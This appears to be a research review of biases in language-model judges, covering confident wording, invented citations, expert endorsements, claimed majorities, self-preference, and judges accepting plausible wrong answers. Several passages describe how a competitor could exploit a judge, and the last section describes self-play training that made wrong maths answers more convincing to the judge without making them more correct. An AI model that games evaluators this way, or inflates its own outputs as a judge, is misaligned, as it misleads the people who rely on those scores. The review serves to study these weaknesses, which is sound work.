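When both answers were wrong and GPT-4o-mini named a winner, it chose the assertive answer 116 times and the hedged one 30 times. Those 146 verdicts are only 11% of the pairs, but they suggest that the judge favoured assertive wording itself rather than well-placed confidence.

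Tie-breaking may also explain why GPT-4o lost so badly to GPT-3.5 Turbo once its answers expressed doubt. Both answers in that comparison could be right or both wrong, so judges had more cases in which to choose by wording.

### Newer judges usually reject confident falsehoods

EMBER's pairwise test gave the judges no reference answer, but those judges are now old. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, also without reference answers, on 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a public set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Llama-3.3-70B reworded the wrong answers to sound certain and the correct answers to sound tentative. The judge then had to choose the factually correct answer, with the answers shown in random order.

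With a standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer in 99.0% of pairs, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in 92.4%, and Google's Gemma 4 26B in 92.8%. All three did worse in a separate test in which the wrong answers included invented citations.

Yin and colleagues did not report the judges' accuracy on the original answers, so we do not know how many errors the wording caused. It caused at most 5 errors in 500 for Claude, 38 for gpt-oss and 36 for Gemma, which are all the errors the judges made. A warning about confident wording raised the scores of gpt-oss and Gemma to about 96% but left Claude's unchanged, which suggests that wording caused some of those two judges' errors.

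The benchmark may also be easier than it sounds. In the paper's example, the question is what happens to your hair and fingernails after you die. The wrong answer calls it "an indisputable fact" that they keep growing. The paper labels the correct answer "hedged", but it states without any hedge that nothing in particular happens to them.

A pair like this compares a correct answer in plain wording with a false one in emphatic wording, and EMBER's judges preferred plain answers to emphatic ones. If many of the 500 pairs are similar, the scores overstate how well the judges would handle a correct answer that admits doubt. The researchers checked 50 examples by hand and found that they read naturally and kept their factual content, but this does not establish that each one contained a hedge.

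### Emotional wording can lose a contest

Forceful wording can also count against an answer. Lukassen and colleagues took 150 of the pairs in which both answers are correct but one is clearer, and rewrote answers in cheerful, sad, angry and fearful tones. When the clearer answer was emotional, the typical typed decision model chose it in 42% of cases, down from 99%, and the typical language-model judge from 2026 chose it in 30%, down from 97%. An emotional tone on the less clear answer made almost no difference, because the judges already rejected that answer.

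For the typical 2026 judge, 56% of verdicts stayed the same when the clearer answer was rewritten in a cheerful tone, compared with about 25% when the tone was sad or fearful and only 20% when it was angry. The angry answers could be very assertive. One, about the price of two cars, includes "obviously" and ends with "end of story!"

These results do not isolate the effect of tone, because an emotional rewrite can also make the clearer answer less clear. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which would make sense if some had made the answer worse and others had changed only its tone. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that testing this would require human judgments of the same answers. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that judges reward any answer that sounds confident.

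### When confidence decides a verdict

The experiments suggest that confident wording matters more when the judge is less able to tell which answer is right. In EMBER's pairwise tests, the less accurate a judge was on plain pairs, the more accuracy it lost when the correct answer expressed doubt. The loss ranged from 5 points for GPT-4o, the most accurate judge, to 30 for Llama-3-8B, the least accurate.

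Typed decision models offer more direct evidence because they give a probability for each verdict. Lukassen and colleagues did not test epistemic markers on these models. Across most of the cues they did test, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. The two exceptions were emotional tone and citations on the better answer, which changed even high-probability verdicts.

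Wording may also count for more when no answer is strictly correct. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) asked judges to score answers to job interview questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a score of 1 to a candidate who would "try to" take feedback constructively and see it as a chance to grow. The researchers suspect that the tentative phrasing caused the low score. This is weak evidence of a penalty for doubt, because the judge's stated reason was a lack of detail, which is a fair criticism of a one-sentence answer even if it sounds confident.

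A competitor with an unsupported claim has the best chance of winning when the judge has no reference and does not know the answer. PolyJudge-Uncertain always supplied a reference, and TruthfulQA asks about well-known misconceptions that a strong model has probably learned to recognize. On an obscure technical point, two conflicting answers may look equally plausible to the judge. If the judge then prefers the more confident answer, as GPT-4o-mini did, the competitor who leaves out any doubt will usually win, whether or not the claim is true.

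## Do citations, credentials and claimed majorities sway judges?

A competitor can also back a weak claim with an invented source, an expert's approval or a supposed majority. Judges from late 2026 penalize invented citations added to the end of an answer, but three other recent judges often accepted false claims that had invented research built into them. Claimed majorities hardly affect the language-model judges of 2026, though they sway most typed decision models.

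Authority bias is the tendency to rate an answer higher for citing a source that adds no evidence. Bandwagon bias is the tendency to side with a claimed majority. A real study that supports a claim is a good reason to believe it, so trusting a source is not always a bias. But a judge without a search tool has only the text, and an invented reference can look just like a real one.

### Early judges trusted fake references

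According to Lukassen and colleagues, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that fake references swayed both human and language-model judges. The CALM benchmark from the same year also described judges as favoring citations. Lukassen and colleagues tested 15 judges in 2026, and only the oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, still favored citations.

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan and colleagues (2024) gave models web pages that disagreed about a controversial question. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored whether it contained scientific references. They were answering questions rather than judging answers, so this is only indirect evidence about judges.

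### Newer judges avoid answers with an appended citation

Lukassen and colleagues used 150 questions from preference datasets. For each answer, GPT-4-Turbo invented a book, a web address and a quotation from a famous person, and the researchers appended one of these in parentheses. The table shows how often each judge chose the better answer.

| Judge | No citation | Citation on the worse answer | Citation on the better answer |
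|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 94% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71% | 90% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 89% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67% | 88% | 31% |
| Typical typed decision model | 66% | 81% | 41% |

The typical language-model judge from 2026 usually rejected an answer with an invented citation, even when that answer was the better one. It picked the better answer 67% of the time without the citation, 89% with the citation on the worse answer, and 31% with it on the better one. These changes were larger than those of the typical typed decision model. GPT-6.1 Sol reacted most strongly, choosing the answer with the citation in only 6% of cases when it was the worse answer and 27% when it was the better one.

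There is some evidence of the same penalty in pointwise judging. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, asked judges to score answers to 50 questions from 1 to 10. An incorrect or irrelevant reference lowered GPT-4o's average score from 9.12 to 3.94. A factual error lowered it about as much, to 4.00, while padding lowered it only to 8.78.

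The size of this drop is doubtful, though. Gao and colleagues kept only altered answers that GPT-4o had scored at 9 or more, and it is unclear how the same judge could then give them an average below 4. The direction of the effect does match GPT-4o's penalty in the table.

### Invented research inside false claims

Yin and colleagues got what looks like the opposite result. In their authority test, which also uses 500 questions from TruthfulQA, Llama-3.3-70B rewrote each wrong answer to include one or two invented citations and some academic jargon. One rewritten answer cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." as evidence that phones die if charged past 100%. The correct answer is that nothing in particular happens.

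Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer in 78.8% of pairs, gpt-oss-120b in 71.2% and Gemma 4 26B in 51.0%. Gemma's score was about what random guessing would produce, whereas always choosing the answer with the citation would have scored zero.

These figures do not measure how many errors the citations caused, because the researchers did not report accuracy on the unaltered answers. The closest comparison is their confidence test, in which the wrong answers were emphatic but cited nothing. The same three judges scored 20, 21 and 42 points higher on that test, which suggests that the citations lowered accuracy considerably.

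But the correct answers may also have differed between the two tests. Yin and colleagues call the correct answers in the authority test "unembellished" in the main text, but in the appendix they describe degrading correct answers by making them casual or hedged. One correct answer, which denies a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, ends with "not totally sure though". Some judges may have rejected it because of that doubt rather than because they trusted the citation. Warning the judges about authority bias reduced the errors, but the warning also included an instruction not to penalize casual or unsure answers, so the reduction doesn't show which of the two caused the errors.

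### Why the two results differ

No judge appears in both studies, so the models may partly explain the different results. Lukassen and colleagues tested later versions of Claude than Opus 4.6, and no Gemma or gpt-oss models. The tests also differ in several other ways.

In the study by Yin and colleagues, the source is part of the claim and looks like the reason to believe it. Lukassen and colleagues added theirs to an already complete answer, where it may look like clutter. This difference in placement could explain much of the gap between their results, but nobody has put the same citation in both places and compared the verdicts.

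Yin and colleagues asked their judges only which answer was correct, so irrelevant additions should not have mattered. The judges in the other study had to weigh six qualities, including helpfulness and relevance, on questions ranging from code to role play. A book reference after a line of role play makes the answer worse, so a judge could fairly mark it down. Those judges also wrote a short explanation before the verdict, which may have helped them notice a suspicious source, while Yin and colleagues told theirs to return only the verdict.

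Some of the appended citations are absurdly implausible. In one example, the question is about the last step in a bird's development, and the answer is that the bird leaves its nest. This answer is attributed, through an invented quotation, to a 1994 interview with Nelson Mandela on independence and growth.

For the typical 2026 language-model judge, adding a quotation to the better answer did about as much damage as adding a book: 59% of verdicts stayed the same with a quotation, 60% with a book and 69% with a web address. This suggests that absurdity isn't the main reason for the penalty, because if it were, quotations should have done far more damage than books. Quotations did do more damage among typed decision models, which kept 65% of their verdicts with a quotation, 76% with a book and 78% with a web address. However, even the books look odd, because the template inserts the word "topic"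 and a list of keywords into each reference.

Yin and colleagues have no baseline for what the judge would have chosen without the appeal to authority, so some of the errors they attribute to authority may have other causes. In one example, the question is what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism confirmed. The wrong answer is that the 1998 paper documented a link between vaccination and autism. The paper exists, although the journal later retracted it, and the wrong answer responds more directly to the question than the correct one does. A judge might choose it for its relevance, as the models tested by Wan and colleagues might have done.

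The two results are compatible if a citation helps when it appears to be the basis of a claim and hurts when it looks superfluous. This explanation is plausible but needs testing on the same judges and questions. If it is right, a competitor would gain by building an invented study into its argument and lose by adding a reference at the end.

### What real citations could show

A judge may be right to penalize an invented source. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that only a test with real citations can show whether their judges are wrong to avoid cited answers.

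In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) came closest to such a test. They gave seven models true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine, with a real citation, an invented one or none. The models responded to one claim at a time rather than choosing between answers. Another model, given the correct label for each claim, then decided whether the response contained false information (a hallucination).

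Invented citations made every model more likely to get a true claim wrong. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2 to 22 for Llama 3.1 8B. Real citations also made six of the seven models more likely to make this mistake, with an increase of 16 points for GPT 5.4 mini.

Invented citations reduced errors on false claims by 7 to 14 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT 5.4 mini and Llama, but increased them by up to 5 points for two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini. DeepSeek hardly changed. The Claude and GPT models apparently became less likely to accept any claim with a citation, true or false, which resembles the penalty in the table above. The Gemma models became slightly more likely to accept false claims, and a Gemma model also did worst in the authority test by Yin and colleagues.

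This benchmark counts a citation as "real" if it exists, whether or not it supports the claim. Khurana and colleagues took half of the citations from a different field than the claim, and gave the general-knowledge claims references from science, medicine and law. A model may therefore be right to discount such references.

A better experiment would take both correct and wrong answers and compare four versions of each: one without a source, one with a real source that supports it, one with a real source on another subject, and one with an invented source.

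- If judges rewarded the supporting source and penalized the other two, their suspicion of invented citations would be sound.
- If they penalized every source, honest competitors would lose by showing their evidence.
- If they rewarded every source, they would have the authority bias that the early studies described.

A real paper cited for a claim it never makes would be the hardest case for a judge to catch. A judge may recognize that a paper does not exist, but to spot a misused one, it has to know what the paper says or look it up.

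### Expert endorsements and famous names

A credential attaches authority to a person instead of a document. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested 11 open models on multiple-choice questions in maths, law and medicine. They added one line stating that a person of a certain rank thinks the answer is a particular option, such as B, and used four ranks in each field.

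Endorsements of wrong answers generally lowered accuracy more when the endorser had a higher rank. Without an endorsement, a DeepSeek reasoning model with 8 billion parameters answered 54% of one set of medical questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 52% when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, 45% when a chief resident did, and 19% when a board-certified physician did. The physician's endorsement also made the model more confident on average.

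The models in this experiment answered questions rather than judging answers, and most were small. The researchers read each model's choice directly from the probabilities of the answer letters, so even the reasoning models did not write out their reasoning first. Some baselines also look unreliable. On the maths questions, a Qwen model scored 11 to 19 points higher with an endorsement of a wrong answer than with no endorsement.

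Deferring to a physician is sensible for someone who doesn't know the answer and has good reason to think the physician is real. Here the judge's only evidence of the credential is a line of text, which a competitor can easily make up.

An expert's writing style may influence a judge much as a title does. Mammen and colleagues recorded a model's activations while it processed correct answers written in the style of a professor and of a high-school student, without any titles. Subtracting the average difference between the two styles from the model's activations made it less susceptible to a misleading endorsement from a named expert. This suggests that the model represents expert style and expert status similarly, but does not show that a judge would prefer an answer because it sounds like a professor's.

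A well-known model's name can serve as a credential for an AI system. Lukassen and colleagues labeled the worse answer with the name of a strong current model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, and the better one with that of an old, weak model, such as Llama-2-7B. Three of the eight typed decision models showed a bias, with an excess of up to 21 verdicts per 100. None of the five language-model judges from 2026 did, and their excess was at most 6 per 100. The prompt for all the judges included an instruction not to favor certain names.

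### Claimed majorities sway typed decision models

To test for bandwagon bias, Lukassen and colleagues used 439 questions with two answers each and added a sentence after the answers saying that 60, 70, 80 or 90% of people believe the worse answer is better.

Five of the eight typed decision models showed a bias. The excess was 27 verdicts per 100 for Clef, 26 for Perplexity Decider, 20 for Jev, 19 for Kev and 12 for Clef Flash. Among the language-model judges, only GPT-3.5 Turbo met the threshold for a bias, with an excess of 15. The five judges from 2026 had excesses of 1 to 6.

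Four of the 2026 judges still showed a small but statistically significant effect, and the intervals for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B extend up to 9. Only GPT-6.1 Sol showed no significant effect.

Larger claimed majorities changed more verdicts. For the typical typed decision model, 87% of verdicts stayed the same when the claimed majority was 60%, compared with 80% when it was 90%. For the typical 2026 language-model judge, the share fell only from 93% to 89%.

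Yin and colleagues tested bandwagon bias on 500 pairs of chatbot answers. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer in 95.4% of pairs, Gemma 4 26B in 90.2% and gpt-oss-120b in 88.4%. They again reported no baseline, but the claimed majority can have caused at most 5 to 12 errors per 100, depending on the judge. This fits the small effects found in the other language-model judges of 2026.

Clef and Perplexity Decider are both built on Qwen3.8-27B, which had an excess of only 6 as an ordinary language-model judge. The change to a typed decision model therefore made the bias about four times as large. Lukassen and colleagues cannot tell whether the cause is the extra training, the form of the request or the lack of a written explanation.

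Writing an explanation gives a judge a chance to dismiss the claimed majority. In one example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote that "popularity is not a measure of accuracy" before choosing the better answer. But Jev also chose the better answer there, with a probability of 0.93 and no explanation.

Lukassen and colleagues put the sentence about the majority outside both answers, as if it came from whoever runs the contest. A competitor usually controls only its own answer, and a judge may be less swayed by a majority claimed there. The risk is clearer in systems that show a judge earlier votes or other judges' verdicts, because a few early mistakes could sway the judges that follow.

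## Do judges favour their own answers and familiar wording?

Judges often choose their own answers, but mostly for reasons other than having written them. A strong model's answer is often the better one, and a judge that gets a question wrong tends to accept other models' wrong answers to it too. After controlling for both, researchers usually find that judges favour their own answers by a few percentage points, though some judges do so by much more.

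Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour answers it wrote itself. It matters in a contest because a competitor may run on the same model as the judge, or on a close relative. The prompt normally doesn't name the writers, so any preference has to come from the text. It could have several causes:

- **Quality.** The judge's own answer is better, so choosing it is correct.
- **Familiar wording.** The judge favours text that resembles what it would have written. Another model's answer in the same style should then benefit just as much.
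- **Recognition.** The judge can tell that an answer is its own and favours it for that reason.

Whatever the cause, self-preference is harmful when the favoured answer is wrong.

### How perplexity measures familiar wording

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word. Researchers can also run it over a finished text and read off the probability it gave to each word that actually appears. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number. For a text of n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

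Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives the words of "The cat sat" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. If the last word is instead "reclined", with a probability of 0.001, the product is 1/8,000 and the perplexity is 20. The two sentences mean nearly the same thing, but the second is less familiar to the model.

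Perplexity is the closest available measure of fluency, because smooth, conventional prose is easy to predict. It is a rough measure, since repetitive text also has low perplexity and a rare but correct technical term raises it. Perplexity also depends on the model, so the same answer can have different values for different judges.

### Early judges favoured familiar wording

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested eight early judges on conversations from Chatbot Arena. They measured self-preference as the difference between two rates of agreement with the users' votes:

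Bias = (agreement when people preferred the judge's own answer) − (agreement when people preferred the other answer)

GPT-4 favoured its own answers most, with a score of 0.52. It agreed with people in 94.5% of cases when they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% when they preferred the other one. Two open models, Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, also favoured their own answers. The other five models scored close to zero, three of them slightly below it.

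This score exaggerates the bias of a model whose answers are usually better. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs, and some of the 278 votes against it were probably mistakes or matters of taste. If GPT-4's answer had been better every time, a perfect judge would always have chosen it and received the maximum bias score of 1.

The answers in the disputed pairs can differ only slightly. In one pair, a user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explains that it cannot see the objects around the user before giving a list, while GPT-3.5 Turbo just gives a list. Neither answer is wrong, but people and GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the plain list, while GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

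To look for a cause, Wataoka and colleagues used perplexity to measure how familiar both answers in each pair were to each of the six open judges. They then compared how often the judge and the human voters chose an answer, given how much more familiar it was to the judge than the other answer. Four of the six judges favoured familiar answers more strongly than people did, as did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models added later.

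They also separated the pairs that contained the judge's own answer from the rest. At the same difference in perplexity, the four judges chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. Authorship therefore seems to have added little once the wording was equally familiar. A competitor could get the same benefit without offering any evidence, by writing in a style the judge finds predictable.

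The researchers could not test their explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, because the probabilities needed to compute perplexity were not available for OpenAI's models. They also did not rewrite answers to change only their familiarity, so the preference may come from something correlated with perplexity, such as length. Longer answers often have lower perplexity because each word has more context before it, and judges of that period tended to favour longer answers.

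### A strong judge is usually right to choose itself

Human votes can't settle whether an answer is correct. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers: maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short Python programs (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponent models and saw each pair in both orders.

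The researchers then looked at pairs with exactly one correct answer and calculated two rates:

Legitimate share = (votes for the judge's own correct answers) ÷ (all the judge's votes for itself)

Harmful rate = (votes for the judge's own wrong answers) ÷ (all pairs in which the judge's answer is wrong and the rival's is right)

On MATH500, the legitimate share was 96.6% for Qwen2.5-72B and 95.2% for Llama-3.3-70B. On the other two benchmarks, it was between 81% and 89% for both models. Models that were better at a task also tended to be better at judging it, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90.

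When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its rival was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Stronger models tended to choose their own answers more often in such cases, most clearly on these two benchmarks.

A judge can have both a high legitimate share and a high harmful rate because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one. Suppose its answer is correct in 96 of 100 pairs, and it chooses itself in all 96. In the other four, it chooses its own wrong answer 86% of the time, or about 3.4 times. Its legitimate share is then 96 of 99.4 votes for itself, or 96.6%, even though a competitor usually loses when it is right and the judge is wrong.

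Chen and colleagues describe this as overconfidence. The judge may also be repeating an error it made while solving the problem. If it makes the same error while judging answers to it, it would also accept another model's answer that contains the error. Removing the judge's own answer from the comparison can test this.

### Most of the bias remains when the judge's answer is removed

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, did this in reproductions of four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues. Their baseline works as follows:

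1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer is wrong, or worse than a rival's.
2. Show the judge both answers and record the probability that it chooses its own.
3. Replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that also lost to the rival, and record the probability that the judge chooses this substitute. If there are several substitutes, average the results.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

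Excess self-preference = P(judge chooses its own inferior answer) − P(judge chooses another model's inferior answer)

On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1%, 20.0 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama-3.2-3B gave its own wrong answers 30.6%, 5.1 points less than it gave other models'. The 54.1% is lower than the 86% above partly because it averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts.

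Roytburg and colleagues conclude from 37,448 pairs that the judge's uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. They found zero or negative self-preference in 44% of the experiments.

Results vary widely between judges. The average is a mean of percentage reductions, many of which exceed 100% because the excess was negative, so judges that disfavoured their own answers cancel out some that favoured them. Excluding two tests on news summaries, the published results average about 39% before the correction and 5 points after it. But the excess was still 23 points for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU and for Gemma-2-9B on AlpacaEval's open-ended instructions. The excess of 20 points for Qwen2.5-72B was measured on only 20 maths problems.

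The baseline may also be removing confident error rather than uncertainty. When Mistral-7B had the correct answer to a maths problem, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answer a probability of 99.6% and other models' wrong answers about 95%. An unsure judge would have given probabilities closer to 50%.

The substitutes have to be about as bad as the answers they replace, which is hard to ensure when quality is a matter of degree. In the news-summary tests, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured other models' inferior summaries over their own by 18 to 23 points. The substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, and may have been better summaries that lost to the rival only narrowly. If so, GPT-4 was right to prefer them.

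For the maths, knowledge and coding tasks, the researchers also tried using only substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over the three tasks, the excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 4.4 to 13.5 for Llama-3.3-70B. These judges therefore seem to favour something in their own reasoning or wording, beyond the conclusion.

### Longer reasoning helps some judges

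Chen and colleagues found that judges had a lower harmful rate when they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. The rate was lower still for versions of the models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length, although that training may have changed more than the length of the reasoning.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the step-by-step test with their baseline and considered the benefit inconsistent, though their figures are somewhat more favourable. The excess was lower with reasoning in 11 of 15 judge-task combinations, including all five on MMLU. On MATH500, however, it was higher for three of the five judges, rising from −2.8 to 18.4 points for Qwen2.5-14B. The comparison is rough because the runs with and without reasoning covered different numbers of problems.

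### Self-preference with yes-or-no criteria

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) presents evidence that neither familiar wording nor difficult questions fully explain the bias. Judges saw one answer at a time and decided whether it met a specific criterion, such as containing no commas. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the criterion was whether a program would pass a particular test. The judge had to decide by reading the code, while the researchers ran it to get the true result.

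They measured self-preference as a ratio of false-positive rates:

Ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge accepts) ÷ (average share of unrelated models' failures that it accepts)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table shows the results for seven of the twelve judges on LiveCodeBench.

| Judge | Unrelated models' failures accepted | Own failures accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
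| GPT-5 | 1.9% | 38.0% | 20.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.3% | 19.9% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.6% | 29.7% | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.3% | 38.0% | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 57.9% | 77.8% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.9% | 52.3% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 7.6% | 6.3% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 almost never accepted a failed program from an unrelated model, but it accepted more than a third of its own. It was also the best at programming in the group, so its few mistakes may have been harder to spot. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 still accepted its own failures 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 12.3 times as often as Qwen 3 235B's, so difficulty explains only part of the gap.

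GPT-5 repeating its own mistakes could explain much of the rest. If it misreads a problem when writing a program, it may misread the problem again when judging that program. This control doesn't rule this out, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons.

On IFEval, whose criteria concern simple instructions, most ratios were only slightly above 1, and only two of the twelve were clearly above 1. More reasoning did not clearly reduce the ratios. GPT-5's was 1.7 with low reasoning effort and 1.6 with high effort, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.6 with both, though the margins of error are wide.

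### Familiarity and recognition in the rubric study

If familiar wording fully explained why judges favour their own answers, they would favour other equally familiar answers just as much. Pombal and colleagues tested this on the nine open models, sorting all answers by their perplexity to each judge. Among the most familiar (lowest-perplexity) quarter, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on HealthBench (a set of medical conversations) and 0.94 on IFEval.

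The LiveCodeBench result is the main evidence against Wataoka and colleagues' explanation, and its margin of error runs from 1.10 to 2.61. A band containing a quarter of all answers is also wide enough that the judge's own may still be the most familiar ones within it. Both studies can be right because they used different kinds of verdict. Familiar wording can affect the verdict more when people choose between two acceptable lists of blue items than when a program either passes or fails a test.

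The researchers also asked each of the nine judges whether it had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own answers that they recognised and 0.72 for those they did not. The ratios were 1.01 and 0.78 on HealthBench, and 1.16 and 1.09 on IFEval, where the two were too close to tell apart.

Recognition is therefore linked to self-preference, at least for code, but may not cause it. A judge may be more likely to label a program as its own if it has rated the program correct. A stronger test would change whether the judge recognises an answer as its own while keeping the answer's quality the same.

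### What a shared model family is worth

A competing system is more likely to use a model related to the judge than the identical model. Pombal and colleagues report that GPT-5 accepted failed programs from its own family 11.9 times as often as those from unrelated models. The only related model in the study was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

That figure is probably too high. In the direct comparison between the two models, GPT-5 accepted its own failures 5.5 times as often as those of gpt-oss-120b. The table shows that GPT-5 accepted 38.0% of its own failures, which implies that it accepted about 7% of gpt-oss-120b's, or 3.7 times the rate for unrelated models. The average of 3.7 and GPT-5's own ratio of 20.2 is 11.9, which suggests that the family figure mistakenly includes GPT-5's own answers. The family figures for other judges, such as 1.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.04 for Gemma 3 27B, may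 have the same problem.

On HealthBench, the researchers had no objective answers, so they compared each judge with the majority vote of five judges. They measured the effect in points on a 100-point scale, after adjusting for each judge's overall strictness.

- GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of 4.6 points but marked gpt-oss-120b down by 1.5.
- The small Gemma 3 4B gave its two larger relatives 8.5 and 5.8 points extra.
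- Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Claude Haiku 4.5 an extra 0.6, and Llama 4 Maverick gave Llama 4 Scout 0.4.

A bonus of four points could decide a close ranking of strong models, but most relatives received far less than that.

The pairwise evidence also suggests that judges favour answers from their own model family only slightly. Roytburg and colleagues repeated their analysis without substitutes from the judge's family, and the results hardly changed. If judges favoured wrong answers from their own family, removing those answers from the baseline should have increased the measured self-preference.

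No study has measured, with every control, how much a model benefits when the judge is from its own family, but for most judges the benefit is probably no more than a few points. It can be larger when the judge assesses code without running it. A model from the judge's family may gain more from making the same mistakes as the judge, although models from other families can make those mistakes too.

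These studies cover models released up to 2025, so they cannot show whether self-preference has weakened in newer judges as position bias has.

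## Why do judges accept wrong answers that look right?

A judge without a reference answer has to solve the problem itself to determine whether an answer is correct. If it doesn't, it can only assess how plausible the answer looks, and a wrong answer can look as plausible as a right one. In one experiment, a small judge could solve 93% of the problems but still accepted most of the wrong answers to them. It rejected nearly all of those answers when it had to write down its own answer first.

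*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) gives an example from grade-school maths. Willowdale has 2,000 people, Roseville has 500 fewer than three times as many, and Sun City has 1,000 more than twice as many as Roseville, so Sun City has 12,000 people. A weak judge accepted an answer that gives 3 × 2,000 − 500 as 550, omits the doubling, calls Roseville "Riceville" and concludes that Sun City has 1,550 people. The answer looks like a good solution, with short steps in a sensible order and a clear conclusion, and its errors are obvious only to someone who does the arithmetic.

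### Judging without solving

When small judges make mistakes, they tend to accept a wrong answer rather than reject a correct one. In *SLMJury* (2026), wrong answers accepted as correct made up about 60 to 65% of the three best judges' errors. That share also depends on how many of the answers were wrong.

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compares how models and people marked GPT-3.5's answers to physics questions. The models typically gave too much credit to wrong answers with a plausible structure. Giving them the correct solution resolved 85% of these cases. But in one case the supplied solution was wrong, and all five models rejected a correct answer because they compared it with that solution without checking the physics.

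Whether a judge accepts a wrong answer also depends on the question it is asked. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tests judges on explanations of denied requests. When asked whether the reasons were correct, three judges gave 84 to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely tracked whether an explanation was faithful to the actual decision, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.56. (AUROC is the chance that a judge rates a random good item above a random bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) When asked instead whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved, one judge reached an AUROC of 0.96. It could hardly answer that question without working out what would happen.

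### Self-play made wrong answers more convincing

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested what happens when a model learns from its own verdicts. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and GSM8K, a public set of grade-school maths problems.

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 training questions. Zhou switched off its longer reasoning, so it returns only a final answer and a brief trace of its working.
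2. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 1 without a reference. A score of at least 0.5 counts as acceptance.
3. A training method called direct preference optimisation makes the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.
4. The process runs a second time.
5. Zhou tests the model on 1,319 new questions and compares its final answers with the correct ones, which neither the model nor the judge ever sees.

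When Zhou rewarded answers that the judge accepted, the share it accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed. The judge's reward, not the training method, therefore caused the gap to widen.

Training made the model's wrong answers more convincing. Zhou tested this with the untrained judge, because the model was judging itself and training could also have made it more lenient. On a subset of 128 questions, the untrained judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after.

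The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, so a preference for length doesn't explain this result. They had a clean structure but wrong arithmetic. The evidence is less clear for a second model, Gemma 3 12B. Its pass rate rose significantly in three of five runs, and in those runs its answers also grew longer. Between 40 and 44% of them reached the length limit, up from 14%, so length may have contributed to the higher pass rate.

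### Calculating the gap

The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy follows from two error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. The accepted answers are the correct ones that the judge did not reject, plus the wrong ones that it let through:

Pass rate = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

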